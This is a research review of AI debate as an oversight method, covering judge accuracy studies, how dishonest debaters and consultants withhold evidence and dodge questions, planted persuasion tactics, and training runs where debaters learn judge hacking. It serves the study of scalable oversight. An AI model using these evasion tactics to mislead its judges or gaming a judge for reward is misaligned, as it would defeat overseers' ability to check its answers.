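Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They started with 1-billion-parameter models and also tried 3 billion and 8 billion, with stronger AI models in place of the human judge. Training failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the subclaims drifted away from the original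 claim, and the estimator gave a probability close to 50% each time, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their results don't establish this, because the models they tested couldn't split a claim coherently, so the results don't show how the incentives would affect models that could. They also kept the debates short and built no arguments with hidden flaws, so they didn't test obfuscation.

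No published experiment appears to have tested prover-estimator debate with human judges. Irving wrote in 2025 that follow-up experiments on scalable oversight since 2020 had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high accuracy target like the one her team set in 2019.

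## How often human judges pick the right side

OpenAI's 2019 team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time but did not publish their actual accuracy. Since 2022, other researchers have measured judges' accuracy in debates between people and between language models. In each experiment, the judge chose between two options, one of them right, so guessing would succeed half the time.

### Short arguments with no follow-up

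In an early experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each writer could use up to 500 characters and three quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

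The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to look through the story before deciding. They saw only the story in some tasks, the story and the quotations in others, and the story, the quotations and both arguments in the rest. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations, so the arguments gave no clear benefit. In a later survey of 91 judges, a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments, but their mistrust was unrelated to their accuracy.

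Neither writer replied to the other, so neither had a question to evade. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need counterarguments to work. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of them. The judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them. The writers never had to defend their counterarguments, so they risked little by making evasive ones.

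### Debates about a story the judge couldn't read

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and verified quotations. The judge could ask questions in every round and decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

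| Who argued | Verdict accuracy in debate | Verdict accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

When people did the arguing, judges picked the right side ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. A gap this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the team added consultancy four months after it began collecting data, and some participants had changed by then. When the team adjusted for differences between judges, the result was only just significant (p = 0.0487).

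Some questions had no clearly right answer, so the team estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

These judges look better when measured by verdict accuracy than by the scoring rule they were given. Each judge tried to maximise log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is their final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who gives the right answer 80% after two extra rounds scores −0.42, one who gives it 50% and stops immediately scores −1, and one who gives it 1% scores below −6.6.

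Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in human debates. In the other three settings they averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so judges would have scored higher by saying 50% at the start, even though they chose the right answer at least 74% of the time. Extra rounds lowered their scores by about 0.2 points on average. The rest of the shortfall came from the probabilities they gave, because a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct verdicts.

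### How consultants hid the evidence

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues recorded the reasons for every wrong verdict, often more than one. In 13 of the about 25 wrong verdicts in human consultancies (52%), the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

The team published a debate and a consultancy on the same question to show how the two differ. In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The judge must decide whether Pashkov wants to make the Cubans scapegoats for his own plans, which is the right answer, or to cause trouble for the Americans.

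The dishonest consultant relied on a line in which Pashkov says he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge asked what evidence someone defending the other answer would use. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but said it would be hard to build a case on, and never revealed that Pashkov had planted an invoice to incriminate them. When the judge asked for better evidence of Pashkov's intentions, the consultant asked for a clearer question and repeated the line. The judge tried again, and the consultant quoted the line for the fifth time. The judge apologised for asking. After 11 rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but noted that "evidence could be being hidden".

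The honest debater quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The dishonest debater questioned the relevance of another part of the plot and returned to the Americans. The judge noticed that this debater "hasn't contested any of it" and, after three rounds, assigned the right answer a 99% probability.

Both judges noticed that something was missing, but only the debate judge could find out what it was. The consultancy judge suspected evasion and still voted the wrong way. The team chose these transcripts because they were interesting, so we can't tell from them how common either outcome is.

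Judges could sometimes get the evidence by questioning a consultant carefully. In feedback sessions, participants recommended that judges ask for the text around a quotation, or describe a version of events that supported the other answer and see whether the consultant could disprove it. They also advised dishonest consultants to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other side, or to seem cooperative so that the judge wouldn't become suspicious.

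Judges' questions seemed useful in debates too. In pilot debates where the judge couldn't speak, debaters sometimes repeated the same arguments, and nobody cleared up the judge's basic confusions. The team then let judges take part, but the pilots don't show how much their questions improved the verdicts.

An opponent can supply missing evidence only if they recognise that it matters. Judges reached about 24 wrong verdicts in human debates. In 11 of these, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in nine the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In eight, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not correct the judge's latest reasoning.

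In five of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent. This is the analysis's closest measure of unanswered arguments, but it doesn't show how often dishonest debaters left arguments unanswered or whether judges noticed when they did.

The team didn't tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This didn't always help the honest side, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and dishonest debaters sometimes persuaded the judge that their honest opponent had lied.

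### More persuasive debaters

With GPT-4, judges were no more accurate when there was an opponent, probably because GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges could often spot them without an opponent's help. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

When skilled people replaced the AI model, accuracy rose in debate, where a skilled opponent can find more of the evidence, and fell in consultancy, where a skilled consultant can hide it better. But both the honest and dishonest debaters became more skilled in this comparison, and Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed stronger strategies.

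*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the source text from the judge, but used language models as the debaters. It swapped the order of the two answers so that a preference for the first or second wouldn't favour the correct one. The debates helped human judges substantially, and selecting for more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Persuasive skill can therefore help judges find the truth when both debaters have it. It might not help them detect evasion if they find a fluent evasive answer more convincing than an accurate objection to it.

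### Claims people already have opinions about

Few people have an opinion about an obscure spy story before they hear the debate. In 91% of the debates in Michael and colleagues' data, judges initially gave each side a probability between 45% and 55% of being right. On public issues, a judge may already believe the wrong answer and welcome a weak argument for it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with claims about COVID-19. Half of its 68 judges, all recruited online, held mainstream views about the disease, and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Judges with mainstream views could still get a specific claim wrong. For example, someone who believes masks work might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

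Judges gave an answer before and after each session. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptical ones. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptical judges' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%.

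The abstract reports improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones. These figures measure how much higher final accuracy was after debate than after consultancy, so they overstate how much the debates improved mainstream judges' own answers. The 4.7-point difference isn't statistically significant.

The overall change under consultancy was small, but the consultant was often persuasive. When it argued for the truth against a judge who had started wrong, it changed the judge's mind in 62 of 83 sessions. The judges could tell truth from falsehood to some extent, but when the consultant argued for a falsehood against a judge who had started right, it still succeeded in 71 of 140 sessions, or about half.

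### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One debate was about whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy or had never sustained a fusion reaction at all. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but their main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate. Another 80 people each questioned a consultant.

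Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debates (38 to 53 correct answers). In consultancies, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% (41 to 39 correct answers), even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% accuracy is still close to chance. Someone who made 92 such choices by tossing a coin would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The judges also started below chance, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if they had all ignored the debate and tossed coins.

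Of the 23 judges who changed their answer after a debate, 19 changed to the right one, which chance doesn't explain. This is good evidence that the debates helped, even though the final accuracy is too low to rely on a single judge.

The low starting point came partly from the choice of judges. The researchers balanced each experiment between judges with a true general belief about the topic and judges with a false one, and each false statement fitted the false belief. Someone who thinks nobody has achieved controlled fusion will naturally doubt that a laboratory set a record for it. Debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with a false belief, so they were still wrong more often than right. Among those with a true belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own after the study's correction for multiple tests.

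In another experiment, 89 people answered a question before and after reading a debate about a different part of the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The second figure could be due to chance, so it gives only weak support to the idea that debate corrects a broader misunderstanding.

Highly confident judges were right more often than judges overall. Of the judges pooled from several of the debate experiments, 61.3% picked the right side. Among the 28% who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% did.

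### Fewer right answers lost

Both studies recorded answers before and after each session, so the published percentages reveal how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

| Study and format | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
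| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

Judges corrected their mistakes about as often with one consultant as with two debaters. They picked the right side more often in debates because they abandoned far fewer correct answers. If the debaters' arguments had only offset each other, leaving judges with their first impressions, judges would also have corrected far fewer mistakes in debates than in consultancies.

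This pattern fits what Michael and colleagues found in their transcripts. A dishonest consultant can persuade a judge of the wrong answer by leaving something out, but an opponent in a debate can point out the omission. The totals can't confirm this explanation, because an opponent might also help a judge by repeating the right answer persuasively, without exposing any omission or evasion.

In the smaller study, by Carro and colleagues, judges in debates finished nine points ahead of those in consultancies, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups of 92 and 80. It is clearer that the debate group improved more, but that group started ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct.

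### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 65.3%, by combining judges' answers. After collecting the data, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and weighted each person's vote by confidence. The groups' accuracy was 45.8% using answers from before the debate and 65.3% using answers from afterwards. A simple majority vote gave 62.5%, only two fewer groups correct.

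A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if judges are usually right and make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 44% of the time, the majority will be right about 41% of the time.

The real groups' accuracy also depended heavily on what their members initially believed. With weighted voting, groups were right 86.1% of the time when most members had started with a true general belief, and 44.4% of the time when most had started with a false one. A developer wouldn't know which kind of group it had, because it would be using debate on questions it couldn't answer itself.

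Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, groups of judges talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, people discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

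A group might still catch more evasions than one person, since only one member has to notice an unanswered question and tell the others. The study included group discussions but didn't test this directly. If the same smooth answer fools most of the group, a vote won't correct the mistake.

### Why the results differ

Ranking these experiments by final accuracy would be misleading because the judges' starting accuracy differed. An increase from about 50% to 84% is much larger than one from 63.2% to 70.1%. Carro and colleagues' judges gained 16 points, but about nine of those only brought them up to chance.

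Hiding the source text probably explains much of the difference between the reading experiments. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' study could skim the story, and Michael and colleagues suggest that they may have learned more from doing so than from the arguments. When the story is hidden, a judge has to rely on the debaters and their verified quotations.

In the science debates, neither side had a private text. Judges could compare the two accounts, but they had no similar way to verify them and usually couldn't tell whether a stated fact was true. This is closer to the situation debate is meant to handle.

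The number of turns alone seems to matter less. A second turn made no difference in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, and AI judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were as accurate after one turn as after two. Michael and colleagues' debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, but the judge could always ask for another, so a dishonest debater couldn't count on having the last word. This may discourage evasion more than a fixed number of turns would.

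The judges also had different amounts of practice. Many of Michael and colleagues' judges were competitive debaters who judged repeatedly and learned the right answer after each session. The better half were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the top two were right in all 36 they judged between them. Carro and colleagues recruited members of the public who each judged one debate. Practice may explain part of the gap, but the questions and debaters also differed, so we can't tell from these studies how much.

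### What verdict accuracy leaves out

A correct verdict doesn't show that the judge caught an evasion, and average accuracy combines debates that contain an evasion with debates that don't. Suppose a dishonest debater dodges a question in 30 of 100 debates. If judges are right in 60% of those and 90% of the rest, overall accuracy is 81%. It would also be 81% if judges were right 81% of the time whether or not the debater dodged. The first result would be a serious warning about debate, but the published totals couldn't distinguish it from the second.

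Existing data could help show whether judges notice evasion. Michael and colleagues released their debates, so other researchers could label every unanswered question and compare judges' accuracy in debates with and without one. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* wrote a justification for each final verdict, and some may have mentioned a dodge. A judge who didn't mention a dodge may still have noticed it and based the verdict on something else.

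Michael and colleagues also asked judges to rate how well the debaters had dealt with each other's arguments, from 1 for no engagement to 5 for addressing every argument. Human debaters averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6. Judges evidently thought many arguments had gone unanswered, even in debates between skilled people. But they gave these ratings after learning the right answer, so a judge who gave a low rating may have noticed the dodging during the debate or only in hindsight.

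## Whether judges notice the tactic itself

Researchers can test whether judges notice evasion only if they know which debates contain it, and the surest way to know is to plant it. They write two versions of the same debate, one in which a debater dodges a question and one in which the debater answers it. They then give each version to different judges and ask them what they noticed.

### Hits and false alarms

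The detection rate measures how often judges report a dodge that is there (a hit), but not how often they report one that isn't (a false alarm). A judge can therefore increase the rate simply by being more suspicious.

In a hypothetical example, a suspicious judge and a careful judge each read 200 debates, half of which contain a planted evasive argument.

| | Suspicious judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
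| Hits in 100 debates with a dodge | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms in 100 debates without one | 85 | 10 |
| Share of reports that are right | 51% | 86% |

The suspicious judge catches more dodges than the careful judge but reports them almost as often in debates that have none, so these reports are very weak evidence of a dodge. The careful judge misses 40 dodges, but six out of seven of that judge's reports are correct.

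Even the careful judge's reports become unreliable when dodges are rare. If only 100 of 1,000 debates contained a dodge, the same judge would correctly report 60 dodges and falsely report 90. A developer who penalised every debater this judge accused would mostly punish debaters who had answered the question.

The debates without a dodge should still contain honest moves that resemble one, such as a fair request for clarification. Otherwise a judge could score well by reporting a dodge whenever a reply doesn't start with a direct answer. Researchers should also have the honest debater dodge half the time. If only dishonest debaters dodged, a judge who already knew the right answer could work out who had dodged without noticing the dodge itself.

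### Four tactics in detective stories

Liu and colleagues planted tactics on both sides in this way, but their tactics involved style and reasoning rather than evasion. They used language models to write 68 debates, 17 about each of four short detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a cocktail party. Heel marks in the bedroom carpet point to the thief, but a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets also had a chance to take the necklace.

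One debate about each story had no planted tactic. In each of the others, one side used one of four tactics. A debater who used anchoring kept returning to a fact from the opening and weighed all other evidence against it. A debater who used jargon might describe a witness's small mistake about the time as "a localized temporal inconsistency". A debater who used verbosity added a second reason with its own supporting facts. The fourth tactic was to use one of seven fallacies, such as the straw man, in which a speaker attacks an exaggerated version of what the other side said.

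Liu and colleagues recruited participants online. Each participant judged one debate without seeing the story, and they received a small bonus if they chose the side that accused the culprit. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading too fast, which left 369 judges. Of these, 297 had read a debate with a planted tactic.

The tactics moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own.

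Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used the tactic and 49.7% of the time when the opponent did. The 8.6-point average is half of that gap. When neither side used a tactic, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with a plain debate, then, using the tactic didn't visibly help the first speaker but seemed to help the second speaker a lot. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference between the speakers could be due to chance.

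The verbosity result is also hard to call a bias. The longer speech contained an extra relevant reason, and a judge may have been reasonable to give it some weight.

Verdict accuracy wouldn't have shown any of this, because judges were correct about 51% of the time both with and without a planted tactic, as calculated from the reported figures. The tactics supported the culprit's accuser as often as the other side, so their good and bad effects on accuracy could cancel out.

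### What the judges noticed

After the verdict, the judges rated how noticeable any biased debating was. Those who had noticed some then said which side seemed more biased and picked a description of what each side had done.

| Planted tactic | Reported bias | Named the right side | Named the right tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (72 judges) | 48.6% | – | – |
| Anchoring (74) | 56.8% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
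| Fallacies (76) | 53.9% | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Jargon (75) | 49.3% | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| Verbosity (72) | 61.1% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| All four (297) | 55.2% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

When bias was planted, 55% of judges reported it, but 49% reported bias when none had been planted, so the hit rate alone is misleading. If the tactics had made no difference to these reports, a gap at least this large would still appear about three times in ten.

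Whether the 30% who named the right side did better than guessing depends on how a guesser would answer. The question had five possible answers: either side, both equally, neither, or not sure. Choosing among them at random would give the right answer 20% of the time. But people who have just reported bias will probably name a side. If all 164 judges who reported bias in these debates had picked one of the two sides at random, about 82 would have named the right one (28% of the 297), compared with the 88 who did. The number of judges who named the wrong side would show how much of this was guessing, and it should be in the responses that Liu and colleagues released.

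Judges did recognise verbosity. Of the 25 who correctly said which side had used it, 15 (60%) also named the tactic. For the other three tactics, only 18 of 63 (29%) did, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four tactics at random. A reader can see that a speech is long without following its reasoning. Recognising a straw man requires remembering what the opponent said, and noticing a dodged question requires looking back at an earlier turn.

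Few judges mentioned bias or other flaws in the reasoning unprompted. Liu and colleagues coded 194 explanations that judges wrote for their verdicts in debates with a planted tactic. Only 13 alluded to bias, and another 19 mentioned some other flaw.

Judges who correctly named the side using the tactic voted for it less often than other judges did (48% against 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may have led these judges to discount the argument. However, the judges answered the questions about bias after voting, so their votes could have influenced their answers instead. Someone who has just voted against a side has a reason to call it the biased one. A separate group of judges could look for tactics without voting, which would avoid this problem without making voters more wary.

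Judges who correctly named the side using the tactic also reached the right verdict about as often as the rest (52.3% versus 51.2% of the time). This is not very surprising, since the side using the tactic was often telling the truth. But it is a problem for developers who hope that alert judges will be accurate.

Judges who said they were familiar with the planted bias voted for the side using it just as often as judges who weren't. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

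### How far these results apply to evasion

None of the four tactics was a change of position or an unanswered objection. The instructions for anchoring required the debater to keep responding to the opponent. None of the seven fallacies was equivocation.

The researchers also screened the debates for evasion. An AI judge scored each side on six qualities, including direct engagement with the opponent and "non-evasive conduct", and the researchers regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30. A debater who openly ignored questions would have lost points on both of those qualities.

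In a second check, six AI models judged every debate, and Liu and colleagues kept a version with a tactic only if at least one model moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away. Because this selected for tactics that worked on the models, the 8.6-point shift is probably larger than the effect of a typical attempt at these tactics.

The researchers added a tactic to one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never translated the jargon or objected to the straw man. Debate relies on opponents to do this. The study shows how poorly judges recognise these tactics on their own, and judges might do much better if an opponent pointed them out.

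### Judges who looked for contradictions

In Liu and colleagues' study, nine judges explained their verdict mainly by citing an inconsistency, and eight of them had read a debate with a planted tactic. Only two of those eight voted for the side using the tactic, compared with 119 of the other 188 judges who explained their verdicts. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention to a debate's logical structure can help judges.

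But all nine of these judges chose the right suspect, so whether they voted for the side using the tactic depended only on which side had received it. Six of the eight happened to read a debate in which the tactic supported the wrong suspect. If each side was equally likely to receive the tactic, at least six of the eight would read such a debate about 14% of the time.

All nine had also read the easiest story, in which a star quarterback goes missing and 72% of judges were right. His mother claims that he left his packed lunch at home, but two classmates find it in his locker. Spotting this contradiction requires comparing a character's claim with the evidence, which isn't the same as noticing that a debater has changed position. These judges were also grouped only by the explanation they gave. People who look for inconsistencies may be more careful in general, and judges who would have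 been right anyway may have cited an inconsistency because the story contained one.

Mock trials could provide a better test. Researchers could randomly assign mock jurors to two versions of the same case, one in which a witness contradicts an earlier statement and one in which the witness stays consistent. A difference in verdicts would show that the contradiction mattered. Researchers would also have to ask the jurors what they noticed, because a contradiction could make a witness seem unconvincing without anyone being able to identify it. The same design would work with a debater in place of the witness.

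### Listeners who forget the question

Research on political debates tests evasion more directly. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, ran four experiments in which a politician in a mock debate gave the same answer about universal health care to different questions. Some listeners heard the moderator ask about health care, while others heard a question about illegal drug use. Afterwards, the listeners tried to identify which of four topics the moderator had asked about.

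In the first experiment, 333 people watched the debate on video. When the answer fitted the question, 85% remembered its topic. When the politician dodged the question, only 45% did, and 40% thought the moderator had asked about health care.

When the politician dodged, the instructions listeners had been given made a large difference to whether they remembered the question. Of those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered it, compared with 39% of those given no particular instruction and 25% of those told to consider whether they liked the speakers.

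An obvious dodge was less successful. In the second experiment, with 243 listeners, 54% remembered the question when the speaker dodged one about drugs, compared with 70% when he dodged one about the War on Terror, which was more obvious. Listeners also rated him lower for the more obvious dodge, while the dodge about drugs had no measurable effect on his ratings. In the third experiment, listeners rated a speaker higher for answering the wrong question smoothly than for answering the right one haltingly. A debate judge who rewards fluency could likewise underrate an honest debater who struggles to explain something difficult.

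In the last experiment, with 288 people, keeping the question on screen while the politician dodged it raised the share who remembered the question from 39% to 88%.

Rogers and Norton treat remembering the question as detecting the dodge, but a listener can remember that the question was about drugs without noticing that the answer wasn't. Their remedy was to show the question on the screen, which also gave listeners the answer to the memory test. Nobody asked the listeners whether the politician had answered the question, so the experiments don't measure how often they caught a dodge or mistook an honest answer for one. The instruction to watch for dodges might also have made people suspicious of honest answers.

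Written debate removes some of the difficulty because judges can scroll back to the question. In a preliminary test by Rogers and Norton, 48 people read the politician's answer instead of hearing it, and 94% correctly said it fitted a question about health care. Readers can evidently tell what an answer is about. But a debate judge must also remember to compare the answer with a question that may be several turns back, and a dodge in a technical debate can stay on topic. Showing the question beside the reply should help judges remember to make the comparison, as should a running list of unanswered points. Rogers and Norton warn that the displayed question must be specific, because a vague label such as "the economy" could make a dodge look like an answer.

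Other research suggests that dodging is riskier than these experiments imply. Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, describes a study by David Clementson, a communication researcher at Ohio State University. Participants watched an actor they believed was a real politician either answer all of a reporter's questions directly or dodge one. They tended to judge him less favorably when he dodged. This is compatible with Rogers and Norton's results if the dodges in Clementson's study were easier to notice.

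### Accusations from the opponent

An opponent in a debate can point out a dodge that the judge missed, but can also object to a good answer. Clementson examined transcripts of 14 US presidential debates from 1996 to 2012, in which candidates accused each other of evasion 54 times. The accused candidate had been evasive in at most 35% of those cases, according to Ohio State University's *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions*.

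A judge who believed every accusation would thus have been wrong about two times in three. This figure measures how reliable the accusations were, not what share of real dodges the candidates pointed out. AI debaters may also accuse each other more or less accurately than politicians do. But a dishonest debater has a reason to make false accusations, and the judge has to check each one against the transcript. An experiment on evasion should therefore include both true and false accusations.

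### How well trained readers agree

People who label evasive interview answers do this kind of checking under much better conditions than debate judges have. For *PolERo*, three annotators with undergraduate training in psychology passed a screening quiz and practised on worked examples. They then labelled answers by Romanian presidents over five weeks, spending an average of 69 seconds on each. They discussed difficult cases with an expert in group sessions. The researchers had removed questions with several parts, so each answer had only one question to address.

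All three annotators independently labelled 296 answers. Their agreement was 0.84 out of a possible 1 on whether a reply was clear, ambivalent or an open refusal, and 0.68 on the exact type of evasion. Both figures are higher than the 0.64 and 0.48 for the American interviews, perhaps because of the training and the simpler questions.

Agreement among the annotators varied greatly by type. It was perfect for requests for clarification but only 0.36 for deflection. In one example of deflection, a reporter asks whether forests are a matter of national security, and the president replies that they are "a matter of national spirit". Of all the labels, deflection is closest to the smooth evasion that should worry debate designers.

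Some of this disagreement is only about the kind of evasion, so a study of debate judges would do better to ask whether the debater answered the question than which tactic the debater used. Readers will still disagree about some cases. The American collection described in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* keeps three separate evasion labels for each of 308 answers. Researchers who plant evasive answers in debates could also collect several labels for each one and drop those that careful readers dispute. Otherwise they would count a judge as wrong for taking a reasonable view.

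Annotators also don't have to remember a long exchange or choose a winner, so these agreement figures are probably close to the best that untrained debate judges could achieve.

### Judges who already trust the answer

A judge can also miss a problem because the answer already seems right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always correct.

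In one study, 192 people questioned a model about difficult two-choice questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who used it were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. The arguments did improve accuracy when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters.

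The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, conference version) gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. They read the model's answer and then researched it online. The same model also gave half of them questions to guide their research, but this brought no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

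Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will have 75% accuracy but catch none of the model's errors (a hit rate of zero). Recchia and colleagues suspect that in earlier research, where people seemed to supervise a language model successfully, many of them answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's word on the rest. On factual questions, the people in that research queried the model an average of 4.5 times when they ended up right and 5.6 times when they ended up wrong. The extra queries may not have caused the errors, since people may have asked more about the harder questions.

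These experiments suggest that judges who expect one side to be right may not look hard for that side's evasions, and that letting judges do more research won't necessarily correct this. However, the experiments didn't include an exchange between two debaters or any planted evasions.

### An experiment on evasion

No published experiment appears to have planted unanswered questions or changes of position in AI debates and asked human judges whether they noticed. In recent experiments, researchers have tried to prevent such behaviour. Carro and colleagues, for example, required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning.

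An experiment could take existing debates and rewrite a single reply so that the debater either answers the question, dodges it smoothly, or asks for a clarification that is needed. The opponent would point out the dodge to some judges, let it pass for others, and sometimes make a false accusation. A second set of debates could replace the dodge with a change of position, with an open correction as the honest counterpart.

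If each judge read only one debate, as in Liu and colleagues' study, such an experiment would need nearly 400 judges per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% hit rate from a 50% false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 30%, about 40 judges per version would be enough.

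## What debaters learn when trained to win over a judge

An experiment with untrained debaters measures how well judges handle the tactics those debaters happen to use. Training changes those tactics. If a judge sometimes misses a certain kind of dodge, debaters win slightly more often when they use it, and training that rewards winning leads them to use it more.

Suppose a debater defending wrong answers wins 20% of its debates when it replies to objections directly and 40% when it dodges them. At first it dodges in 1% of debates. If each round of training scales the odds of using a tactic by how often that tactic wins, the odds of a dodge double every round. The debater dodges in 56% of debates after seven rounds and in 91% after ten. By then the judge gets 38% of these debates wrong, up from 20%, even though the judge's skill hasn't changed.

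Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. A debater can learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever wins. But training also improves the opponent, who earns more reward by exposing evasive arguments. Whether debate still works after training depends on whether opponents learn to expose evasion faster than debaters learn to use it.

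Researchers have mostly trained debaters with AI judges, since training takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply. These experiments can show whether debaters learn to exploit a judge's weak points and whether an opponent prevents this, but not which weak points people have. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters are similar models with similar training, so a person supervising a much more capable AI might fail in different ways. Their judge also never changes, whereas a person might learn to recognise a trick after falling for it a few times.

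Early experiments, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time, and tested whether judges became more accurate. More recent experiments let a model produce its own answer and test whether training makes those answers better or just more convincing.

### A critic that kept the judge accurate

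Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The same model played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy, but not in the debate training.

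When Alice trained without a critic, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether she was right. With Bob as the critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that run and training without a critic.

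The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more because developers would use debate on questions without known answers, where they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

Some of this stability may have come from the training setup, because Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate and trained Alice to solve problems on only half of each batch. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

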